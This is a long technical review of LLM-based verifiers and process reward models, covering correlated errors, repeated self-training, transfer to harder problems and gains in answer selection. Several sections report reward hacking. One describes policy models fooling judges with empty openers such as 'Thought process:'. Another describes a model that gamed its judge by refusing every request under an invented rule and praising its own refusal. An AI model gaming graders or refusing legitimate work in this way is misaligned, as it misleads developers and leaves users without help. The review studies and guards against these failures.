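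Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to use the probability that a model gives each answer and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They had nine judge models mark, without a reference answer, 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

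They also compared 130 models, grouped by accuracy, and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, because capable models would agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' used models from 2025 or earlier, so the overlap may differ among current models.

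Goel and colleagues also found evidence that students don't simply copy a supervisor's errors. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, then trained larger models on labels produced by the small ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small supervisors' average of 79.2%. They also trained versions of the larger models on correct labels. On questions that these versions answered correctly and the supervisor got wrong, the students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9% of the time.

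The larger models gained most on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's. This may also help explain why R-PRM outperforms its teacher, since a Qwen mathematics model and a general Llama model may have different weaknesses. However, the finding is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a causal effect would require making two models less similar without changing their capability.

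### Training a policy model to please the verifier

A policy model can learn to exploit a verifier's weaknesses even if the verifier is never trained again. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference and rewarded a match. The policy model ended up writing fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge kept accepting these empty answers.

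The group then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any single response on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
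| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Written reasoning and voting were unreliable defences. When Qwen2.5-72B explained its verdicts and took a majority vote of five, its average fell to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been checking whether the reference answered the question instead of whether the response matched the reference. On general reasoning questions, the same change reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

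Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge using examples with known labels. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just introduces the problem. They labelled these sentences as incorrect answers, added them to 160,000 existing training examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the added sentences was one of the ten test responses. The repaired judge agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did (κ = 0.90), so it had not learned to reject everything. Still, ten fixed responses are an easier test than a policy model that keeps producing new ones during training.

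In the same experiment, one student did not inherit its teacher's weakness. The 160,000 existing labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted two thirds of the empty responses. A 7-billion-parameter judge that an earlier group had trained on these labels alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses, probably because the training data contained few of them for the teacher to mislabel. Whether a student inherits an error depends on how often the error appears in the training data, as well as on how often the teacher makes it.

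*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a subtler problem. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. They then used GRPO to train policy models against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

Most policy models trained with judges that gave scores without reasoning eventually got nearly full marks from those judges, while the gold-standard judge scored them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. When the training judges had learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning, scores from both the training judge and the gold-standard judge kept rising.

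The researchers read 100 of one policy model's answers that both judges had scored highly. In every one, the model refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge had also mistaken these refusals for good answers. The policy model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

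When the small judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the larger gold-standard judge's reasoning, only the training judge's score rose, which is the usual pattern. Copying that reasoning therefore seems to have made the small judges' weaknesses more like the gold-standard judge's. A developer who uses the gold-standard judge to check for exploitation could miss the exploits that work on both it and the small judge. The study covers general requests, where a judge has no definite error to find, so the risk may be lower for mathematical steps.

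Even a policy model that isn't training against the verifier can produce steps unlike those the verifier was trained on. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically. If a verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the policy model tries another approach, which may contain an error that hardly ever appears in the verifier's training data. The verifier may then accept the error because it never learned to recognise it.

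A verifier can be trained on recorded interactions between a policy model and an expert, or on cases that its own decisions produce and the expert then labels. With the same number of examples, training on the recordings can lead the verifier to accept wrong steps at a rate several times higher than training on its own cases does. That multiple grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of verifiers can fit. This is a worst-case result for a specially constructed policy model, so it doesn't predict the size of the effect in practice. But it is a reason to label new solutions from the system in use, since labels on old ones may miss the errors that matter.

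### What repeated training has shown

R-PRM is the most encouraging example of repeated training. It led its teacher by 13 points after one round of preference optimisation and improved further in the next two. But it relied on PRM800K's human labels throughout, like the verifier with human labels in the worked example, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Even human labels don't guarantee improvement, since the RewardBench score of one of Mahan and colleagues' judges fell despite them.

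PRM800K could provide a much better test of a closed loop. A developer could hide its labels, train R-PRM for several rounds on its own majority verdicts, and then use the hidden labels to count the mistakes in each round's training data. A parallel run with the labels visible would show how much the human labels contribute. Counting mistakes separately for each type of error would be especially useful, since the average can improve while a particular weakness gets worse.

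Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the result closest to a null finding. In the later rounds, their model chose its own preference pairs without human labels. They tested its judgement on 500 pairs of solution steps after each stage.

| Stage | 7-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| After one round of DPO | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| After two rounds | 92.0% | 95.2% |
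| After three rounds | 92.2% | 95.6% |

These changes are no larger than random variation on 500 pairs would produce, so three rounds of self-labelling neither visibly harmed nor improved the model's judgement. This was a mild test, because the pairs in these rounds trained the model to write better steps and contained no new critiques. The test labels also came from a model, OpenAI's o1, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with a verifier trained on PRM800K. If both models missed a type of error, the test would not detect it.

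Filtering can make self-generated data useful even without outside labels. In Lee and Liang's experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on solutions that had passed its own repeated checks. Its accuracy rose by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 points on problems from HMMT, both mathematics competitions. This fits the worked example, in which self-labelling helps where most verdicts are right. However, the method runs for only one round and trains the model to solve problems, so errors cannot build up in a verifier.

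Feedback can also make answers worse over several rounds without any training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect. The revised answers ended up worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following the loss grew with each round. A verifier with a mistaken rule can also keep making answers worse, although its errors come from misusing information rather than lacking it.

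None of these experiments reports a verifier's accuracy against human labels in each round as it trains on its own verdicts. The last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2 came closest to such a loop, but the paper doesn't report how often the verifier agreed with experts. The evidence for the individual parts of the feedback loop is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how fast errors grow.

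### Warning signs and safeguards

Some failures are easy to spot in the training logs. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, answers suddenly became very short and the policy model's outputs moved far from those of the original model. A sharp rise in reward can also be a warning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, scores from the gold-standard judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, probably as the policy models learned the trick. Reading a sample of answers whenever this happens takes little effort.

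In the worked example, the verifier's critiques of the false identity became more consistent as they became less accurate, so growing agreement among its critiques is not a sign of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for a related problem, in which models that check one another become consistent while moving away from human judgement.

The most important safeguard is a set of cases labelled by people and never used for filtering or training. ProcessBench already serves this purpose for R-PRM. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates may not carry over from one system to another, so the set should also include recent answers from the current policy model. Developers who adjust the verifier's prompt after studying its mistakes on some labelled cases, as in the calibration procedure of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*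 (2026), need to measure the result on different cases.

Developers should record the error detection rate and acceptance rate after every round, and break them down by type of error. With 500 flawed cases and a detection rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 4 points. A smaller change could be chance, and a serious weakness that affects 1% of cases would barely change the overall rate. F1 alone is not enough, as R-PRM's first round of DPO showed. Keeping a separate test set and tracking both rates are sound ways to detect a problem, but none of the studies here compares training runs with and without these checks.

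Some experimental evidence supports using a teacher from another model family. In *Preference Leakage*, the bias was much smaller when the judge was a different model from the one that wrote the training data, and smaller still when the two came from different series. The work on correlated errors suggests that using another company's model is not enough, especially when the models are highly capable. A developer could measure how often each candidate teacher and the verifier are wrong on the same human-labelled cases, and prefer a slightly less accurate teacher whose mistakes differ from the verifier's.

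Fresh human labels can stop an error from growing without replacing all the automatic ones. In the worked example, the verifier's acceptance rate for the false identity would stay at 60% in the first round if people labelled about 13% of the steps. If they labelled 20% in each round, the rate would fall to 58% and then 55%. A random sample might include very few examples of a rare error, so it makes sense to label more of the types of cases that the verifier judges badly.

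No study here has tested this mixture of labels in a repeated training loop, although two related methods worked. Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to correct a judge's scores afterwards, which reduced its bias towards a related model's answers from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Telling the judge to avoid bias slightly increased it, as did rewording the answers. The 20,000 truncated solutions in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* show that examples with known labels can repair a specific weakness without new human labelling.

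A stopping rule should depend on the human-labelled results, since the training reward may keep rising after real performance has started to fall. A simple rule is to stop and return to the best earlier version if either detection or acceptance falls by more than its margin of error, or if two rounds bring no clear gain. Few rounds may be needed. *LegalDrill* (2026), which uses a teacher to help a small model improve its legal reasoning, found most of the gains in the first one or two of four rounds. However, its judge came from the same model family as its teacher, so preference leakage may have affected the scores.

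Repeated checks also increase the risk of a false alarm. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one in ten rounds would be about 40%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample and using a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the results. This would let a developer check after every round while keeping the overall risk at or below 5%, but the method has yet to be tried with live judges. *PromptOps* (2026) uses a separate controller to decide when a judge needs recalibrating, and reports that repeated recalibration can restore the judge's performance when the cases it evaluates change. That method changes only the judge's prompt, so it is weaker evidence about when to stop training a verifier on its own labels.

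## How well trained verifiers carry over to new datasets

PRM800K contains solutions to MATH problems, all written by one GPT-4-based model. A verifier trained on it may later have to judge harder mathematics, a different subject, or answers from a newer policy model that makes different mistakes. It can stay accurate under one of these changes but not another, so each needs a separate test.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that reward models, especially discriminative ones, generalise poorly to unfamiliar data. It cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the answers. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), states that generative reward models generalise better than discriminative ones. The results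 for individual verifiers are more mixed.

### Harder mathematics

The table compares R-PRM after its first round of DPO with two discriminative verifiers. One was trained on PRM800K's labels, and the other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on a much larger set of labels on which rollouts and a judge agreed. Each cell gives the F1 score on one part of ProcessBench, with the acceptance rate in brackets.

| Part | R-PRM | Discriminative, PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
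|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.7 (91.7) | 68.2 (95.3) | 82.4 (96.4) |
| MATH | 76.9 (83.5) | 62.6 (90.1) | 77.6 (90.4) |
| OlympiadBench | 63.8 (67.8) | 50.7 (87.3) | 67.5 (85.5) |
| Omni-MATH | 60.1 (65.6) | 44.3 (86.1) | 66.3 (83.0) |
| Average F1 | 70.4 | 56.5 | 73.5 |

She et al. infer that R-PRM has learned a way of reasoning that generalises, because it scores above 60 even on the two olympiad-level parts. It outscores the PRM800K verifier on every part, but its scores fall almost as much on harder problems. Between MATH and Omni-MATH, R-PRM loses 16.8 points and the PRM800K verifier loses 18.3.

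The two verifiers also make different mistakes. On Omni-MATH, the PRM800K verifier still accepts most correct solutions but finds only 29.8% of the errors. R-PRM finds 55.5% of the errors but rejects about a third of the correct solutions, partly because DPO made it stricter.

The threshold test by She and colleagues, described in the section on preference optimisation, gives a similar result. With the best threshold for each dataset, the PRM800K verifier scores 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench than on MATH, and R-PRM scores 12.9 points lower, so the test doesn't show that R-PRM loses less on harder problems. R-PRM's advantage is that the standard threshold already suits it on both datasets, which helps a developer who has no labels for the new data. With a few hundred labels, the developer could adjust the PRM800K verifier's threshold instead.

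R-PRM's lead over the PRM800K verifier is 11.9 points in the first version of the paper (She et al.) and 13.9 in the final version, although R-PRM's own score is the same in both. The final version corrects an error in the first, which listed the PRM800K verifier's average as 58.5 when its scores on the four parts average 56.5.

The final version also leaves Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B out of its tables. The omission is consistent with the headline claim, which covers only verifiers trained on the same data, but it makes R-PRM look far ahead of every other trained verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, and R-PRM passed it only in the third round of DPO, with 74.1. She et al. report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on 1.8 million examples, somewhat more than its developers report.

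On Omni-MATH, which has harder problems, that verifier finds 55.2% of the errors, almost the same share as R-PRM, but passes 83.0% of the correct solutions. A verifier can therefore find this many errors in solutions to olympiad problems without rejecting a third of the correct ones. A discriminative verifier can also do well on these problems if it has enough training data.

### New subjects

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM only on mathematics, then tested it on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice test, and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A policy model wrote several answers to each question, and the verifier's scores determined which answer to use. Accuracy with ThinkPRM was 8 points higher in physics and 4.5 points higher in programming than with a discriminative verifier trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K. The physics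 figure comes from the test with 32 answers per question, where accuracy with the discriminative verifier dropped sharply, so it is probably one of the comparisons more favourable to ThinkPRM.

Both tests are small. If a share p of n questions ends with a right answer, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 5 points for the 86 physics questions and 3.5 points for the 200 programming questions. If the verifiers had been tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 7.6 points in physics and 5 points in programming, so neither lead would be clearly larger than chance.

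The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both verifiers were tested on the same questions, so only the questions where they led to different outcomes matter. In physics, a lead of 8 points is seven questions. If the outcomes differed on 17 questions, ThinkPRM would have done better on 12 and worse on 5. Two equally good verifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. In programming, a lead of 4.5 points is nine problems. If the outcomes differed on 41 problems, the split would be 25 to 16, and equally good verifiers would produce one at least this uneven about 21% of the time.

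The same leads would be stronger evidence if the outcomes differed on fewer questions, so a firm conclusion would require the results for each question. Because both leads are in the same direction, together they make a real advantage more likely than either does alone, but they can't show whether it is 2 points or 10.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with better controls in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They built four verifiers on the same base model: a discriminative and a generative one that judge whole answers, and one of each that judge steps. In mathematics, both generative verifiers chose better answers than the discriminative ones. They then trained and tested all four on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects. The generative verifier for whole answers was the best overall, but the generative verifier for steps did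 worse than both discriminative verifiers. The pattern was the same with two other base models.

After training the verifiers on MMLU-Pro, the group also tried them on new tests in science, medicine and law. On the medical and legal questions, both generative verifiers clearly outperformed the discriminative ones. In science, the generative verifier for whole answers was again the best. This is better evidence than ThinkPRM's that written reasoning helps with new subjects, but it favours judging the whole answer at once.

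Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results of the generative step verifier. One is that a step verifier has to judge every step correctly, so its mistakes accumulate over a long answer. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the expected squared error of its log score grows at least linearly with the number of steps, while that of a whole-answer verifier stays below a fixed limit. In their data, the step verifiers' F1 also fell further as answers got longer.

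The other explanation is that the label-match filter skewed the training data towards shorter answers, because a teacher is less likely to match every step label in a long one. The filter left 171,780 critiques for training the whole-answer verifier but only 94,156 for the step verifier. The step verifier tended to do worse in subjects where filtering had changed answer lengths more (a correlation of −0.625). Loosening the filter and having another model improve the labels didn't help, but these changes hardly brought the lengths closer to those in the test data, so the result is only weak evidence against this explanation.

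Lee and colleagues' scoring also favours verifiers that judge whole answers, because it counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. A step verifier that rejects these solutions is correct according to its labels but is scored as wrong. The results therefore apply more to choosing answers than to finding errors.

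Verifiers trained on other material have so far carried over poorly to mathematics. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a verifier trained on computer-generated symbolic problems. Its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000, still far below any verifier in the table above.

### Answers from newer models

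Newer reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. Most step verifiers were trained on data that stops at the first error, so that data contains few examples of successful corrections. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) collected solutions with correct final answers and measured how often three discriminative verifiers accepted them.

| Verifier | Every step correct | Mistake later corrected |
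|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

The group then trained a verifier with different labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, but one that corrects it or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. On individual steps, this verifier had an F1 of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. (This is the usual F1, calculated from precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores.) The same policy model wrote the training and test solutions, which gave the new verifier an advantage. The result therefore shows that better labels help with self-correction, but not that the verifier would work as well with another policy model.

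Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested verifiers on solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of the time. They took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the steps, and the labels then went through three rounds of review. In 78.5% of the samples, the problem has no single final answer that a verifier could have memorised or could calculate, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

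The table shows how well verifiers located the first error. The last column gives their average F1 on ProcessBench, where available.

| Verifier | Error detection | Acceptance | F1 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3 | 76.2 | 45.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 | – |
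| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0 | 55.6 | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 25.6 | 44.4 | 32.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 | 58.0 |

The two discriminative Qwen verifiers lost about 41 points each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which generated R-PRM's seed critiques, marked nearly everything correct and located the first error in only two of 158 flawed solutions. Using it to label proofs like these would produce almost no useful critiques of errors.

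Some of these rates are imprecise because they are based on few correct solutions. Judging by the percentages, only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. The discriminative verifiers seem to have been scored on only about 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions, probably because the rest were used to set their thresholds. With 18 solutions, the standard error of an acceptance rate is about 12 points. The drop from ProcessBench is still much too large to be due to chance.

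It is less clear how much of the drop comes from newer policy models, because the problems are also harder, more of them require proofs, and the labelling rules are stricter. A step counts as wrong if it lacks sufficient justification, even if its conclusion is true. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at one point and treated them as identical. This doesn't follow, since x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. Some of the other disagreements may be about how much detail a proof needs.

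Comparing policy models within Hard2Verify isolates their effect better, because the labelling rules and the pool of problems are the same. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions written by all three models. Each found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, which got 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. A verifier that does well on older models' answers will therefore probably miss more of the errors that stronger models make.

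Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote of up to 16 critiques was hardly better than a single critique for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, when it was set to reason briefly. Letting it reason for longer raised its F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. R-PRM gained much more from sampling on ProcessBench, so a developer can't assume that extra critiques will help as much on unfamiliar proofs.

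### Benchmark standings in 2026

The scores from 2025 are out of date. In 2026, TIPS, which rewards only a prediction about the whole solution, scored 85.2 on ProcessBench with a 4-billion-parameter model, well above R-PRM and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier. OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 87.9 in 2024. Because the top scores leave little room for improvement, ProcessBench is now more useful for finding weaknesses in small verifiers than for ranking strong ones.

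Kong and colleagues ran more difficult tests on proofs in July 2026. Experts graded 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and 11 models then judged the same proofs. The table shows six of the models. Error detection here is the share of invalid proofs that a model rejected. The last column also requires the model's explanation to agree with the experts'.

| Model | Error detection | Acceptance | F1, verdict only | F1, verdict and explanation |
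|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 78.1 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 82.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 96.4 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

By then, the best open models were about as good at this task as the best closed ones. Leniency was still the main problem, even for some of the strongest general models. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in trained step verifiers, both discriminative and generative, and attributes it partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones.

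A verifier that does well on one set of proofs may do worse on another. When gpt-oss-120b judged every step of the solutions in Hard2Verify, it marked at least one step wrong in 79.7% of the flawed ones, about twice the share of invalid proofs it rejected in Kong and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompts, and Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Still, a developer who had seen only the Hard2Verify result would have expected the model to miss far fewer invalid proofs in the other test.

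Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, which reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs and outperformed GPT-5.5. But they trained it on about 2,000 expert-graded proofs of the benchmark's own problems, and the held-out proofs probably concern the same problems. If so, the result shows what training can achieve on familiar problems. The verifier trained on Lean-checked proofs, described in the section on labelling, is better evidence of transfer, because on Hard2Verify it clearly outperformed the same model trained on PRM800K.

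*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a discriminative verifier for code and logic that learned from a stronger teacher without critiques. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The verifier learned to predict how confidently the teacher routed tokens at each step. In use, the verifier picks the weakest step in an answer, and the policy model rewrites the answer from there.

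This verifier matched or outperformed the best competing verifier in all 30 combinations of six tests and five policy models, with an average lead of 1.4 to 1.7 points depending on the policy model. The results cover five random seeds, and two of the policy models have a different architecture from the teacher. This is good evidence that a verifier can work with several policy models, although all five date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence for new subjects is weaker, because the training questions came from datasets related to the tests. There is even less evidence for agent tasks. The verifier for household agents in the section on labelling improved success rates, but its developers had trained it for the same simulator.

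### Does written reasoning carry over better?

ThinkPRM and the discriminative verifier share a base model that could already reason about many subjects, but they differ in how much verifier training they received as well as in whether they write critiques. ThinkPRM learned from only 1,000 critiques, while the discriminative verifier was trained on about 712,000 step labels in mathematics. That much narrow training may have weakened the discriminative verifier's ability in physics and programming. Training a discriminative verifier on the same 8,000 labels as ThinkPRM would help separate the effect of writing critiques from the effect of the extra training.

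The generative verifiers in Lee and colleagues' experiment also used more computation. A discriminative verifier took about 0.0005 seconds per answer, while the generative verifiers, which wrote ten critiques each, took 0.0306 seconds for steps and 0.0571 for whole answers, or roughly 60 and 110 times as long. As with R-PRM's lead on ProcessBench, some of their advantage may therefore come from the extra computation.

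Some base models may have seen the test problems or their answers during training. This could help a generative verifier more, because it can write down a remembered answer and compare the solution with it. To check whether their whole-answer verifiers relied on remembered answers, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution but replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. Scores dropped sharply, so the verifiers were not simply recognising final answers. But a verifier that reads the steps can still benefit from knowing the answer.

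Hard2Verify reduces this risk by using recent problems, but it can't settle the question either, because it compares general models that write their reasoning with discriminative verifiers that are older and mostly much smaller. The best evidence that written reasoning carries over better comes from whole-answer verifiers in new subjects, when the developer has the extra compute. The evidence for step verifiers is mixed. In harder mathematics, the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B show that a large set of good labels can help at least as much as written reasoning.

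### Building a transfer test

A good transfer test changes one thing at a time and is large enough to detect the expected difference.

1. To test the effect of a newer policy model, have the old and new models solve the same problems. To test difficulty, have one policy model solve both easy and hard problems.
2. Agree on what counts as a wrong step before labelling begins. Hard2Verify counts missing justification as an error, along with every step that depends on an earlier error. Kong and colleagues' experts instead separate errors that invalidate a proof from those that are easy to repair, because the first error in a proof is often a minor slip.
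3. Choose problems published after the training data of both the verifier's base model and the teacher ends. Include proofs, so that remembering a final answer isn't enough.
4. Set the threshold and prompt on familiar data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes choosing a threshold on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench before testing on the other parts. Then choose the threshold again on half of the new data and test on the other half. The difference shows how much of the loss a developer could recover with a few labels. The prompt matters too. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of only the first error, GPT-5's F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.
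5. Include the untrained base model and a discriminative verifier trained on the same labels, and give all of them similar amounts of computation.

The number of test questions needed to compare the verifiers depends on how often they lead to different outcomes. If the outcomes differ on 20% of questions, a developer needs about 770 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point difference at the 5% significance level. That is nearly four times as many as in ThinkPRM's programming test.

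Tests on hard problems also need enough correct solutions. Measuring an 80% acceptance rate with a standard error of 3 points takes about 178. In Hard2Verify, 21% of solutions were entirely correct, so a developer would have to label about 850 to get that many. At Hard2Verify's average of 90 minutes for the first grading, this would take roughly 1,300 hours before any review. Adding problems that the policy model usually solves would reduce the work, but the correct solutions would then be easier to judge than the flawed ones. Solutions to the same problem also tend to share errors, so the developer should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole problems instead of individual solutions.

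## What a better verifier adds when choosing answers

A higher score on ProcessBench is useful only if it leads to better answers. She et al. tested this on six sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model. In best-of-N, the policy model wrote eight complete answers and the verifier picked one. In guided search, the policy model wrote eight versions of the next step, the verifier picked one, and the two repeated this until the answer was complete.

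The table also includes a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer among the eight and needs no verifier. The last column shows the share of problems where at least one of the eight answers was right.

| Test | One answer | Majority vote | Best-of-8 | Guided search | Any of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
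| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 58.5 |
| College Math | 38.6 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
| Minerva Math | 37.2 | 42.7 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 |
| Average | 41.0 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 |

Best-of-8 with R-PRM gains 8.6 points over a single answer, which is the figure the paper emphasises. The vote alone gains 7.0 points, so R-PRM adds only 1.6, while a perfect verifier would add 13.4.

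Even the 1.6 points depend heavily on small tests, because the average gives all six equal weight. AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and about half a point in the average. Best-of-8 solved two more of AMC's 40 problems than the vote did, and those two account for half of its overall lead. Judging from the percentages, best-of-8 solved 20 more problems than the vote out of roughly 1,240, and guided search solved three more than the vote. Without AMC, guided search would average about a point less than the vote.

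### Benchmark scores and answer accuracy

She and her colleagues ran the same tests with eight other verifiers, and R-PRM was the only one to beat the vote in either setting. Across all nine, the correlation between ProcessBench F1 and accuracy is 0.83 for best-of-8 and 0.73 for guided search. Without R-PRM, the correlations fall to 0.70 and 0.22. Verifiers with higher ProcessBench scores therefore tend to choose better among complete answers, but the evidence for guided search comes almost entirely from R-PRM.

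The gain from a better verifier is also small. Roughly seven extra points of F1 on ProcessBench went with one extra point of accuracy in best-of-8. The discriminative verifier trained on PRM800K beat another verifier, Math-PSA-7B, by 16 points of F1 but by only half a point in best-of-8, and it did slightly worse in guided search. One likely reason is that ProcessBench tests whether a verifier accepts or rejects each solution correctly, while best-of-N depends on how it ranks several answers to the same problem.

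Guided search also needs a verifier that can recognise when a step makes progress, which ProcessBench doesn't measure. A verifier that judges only correctness gives a correct but useless step the same score as a useful one.

She and her colleagues also tried R-PRM on a reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-7B, using AIME 2024. R-PRM chose among eight candidates for each of the first 30 steps, and the model then finished the solution alone. Average accuracy over 16 completions rose from 54.5% to 60.8%. This is encouraging, but the gain equals about two of the 30 problems, and the test didn't include a majority vote.

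Khalifa and colleagues ran similar tests with ThinkPRM. In best-of-N on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the 14-billion-parameter version did better overall than a majority vote and matched or beat a discriminative verifier at every number of answers tested. It helped most on harder problems. On MATH-500, they used a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, instead of picking the top-scoring solution. ThinkPRM's result there therefore also benefits from agreement among the solutions.

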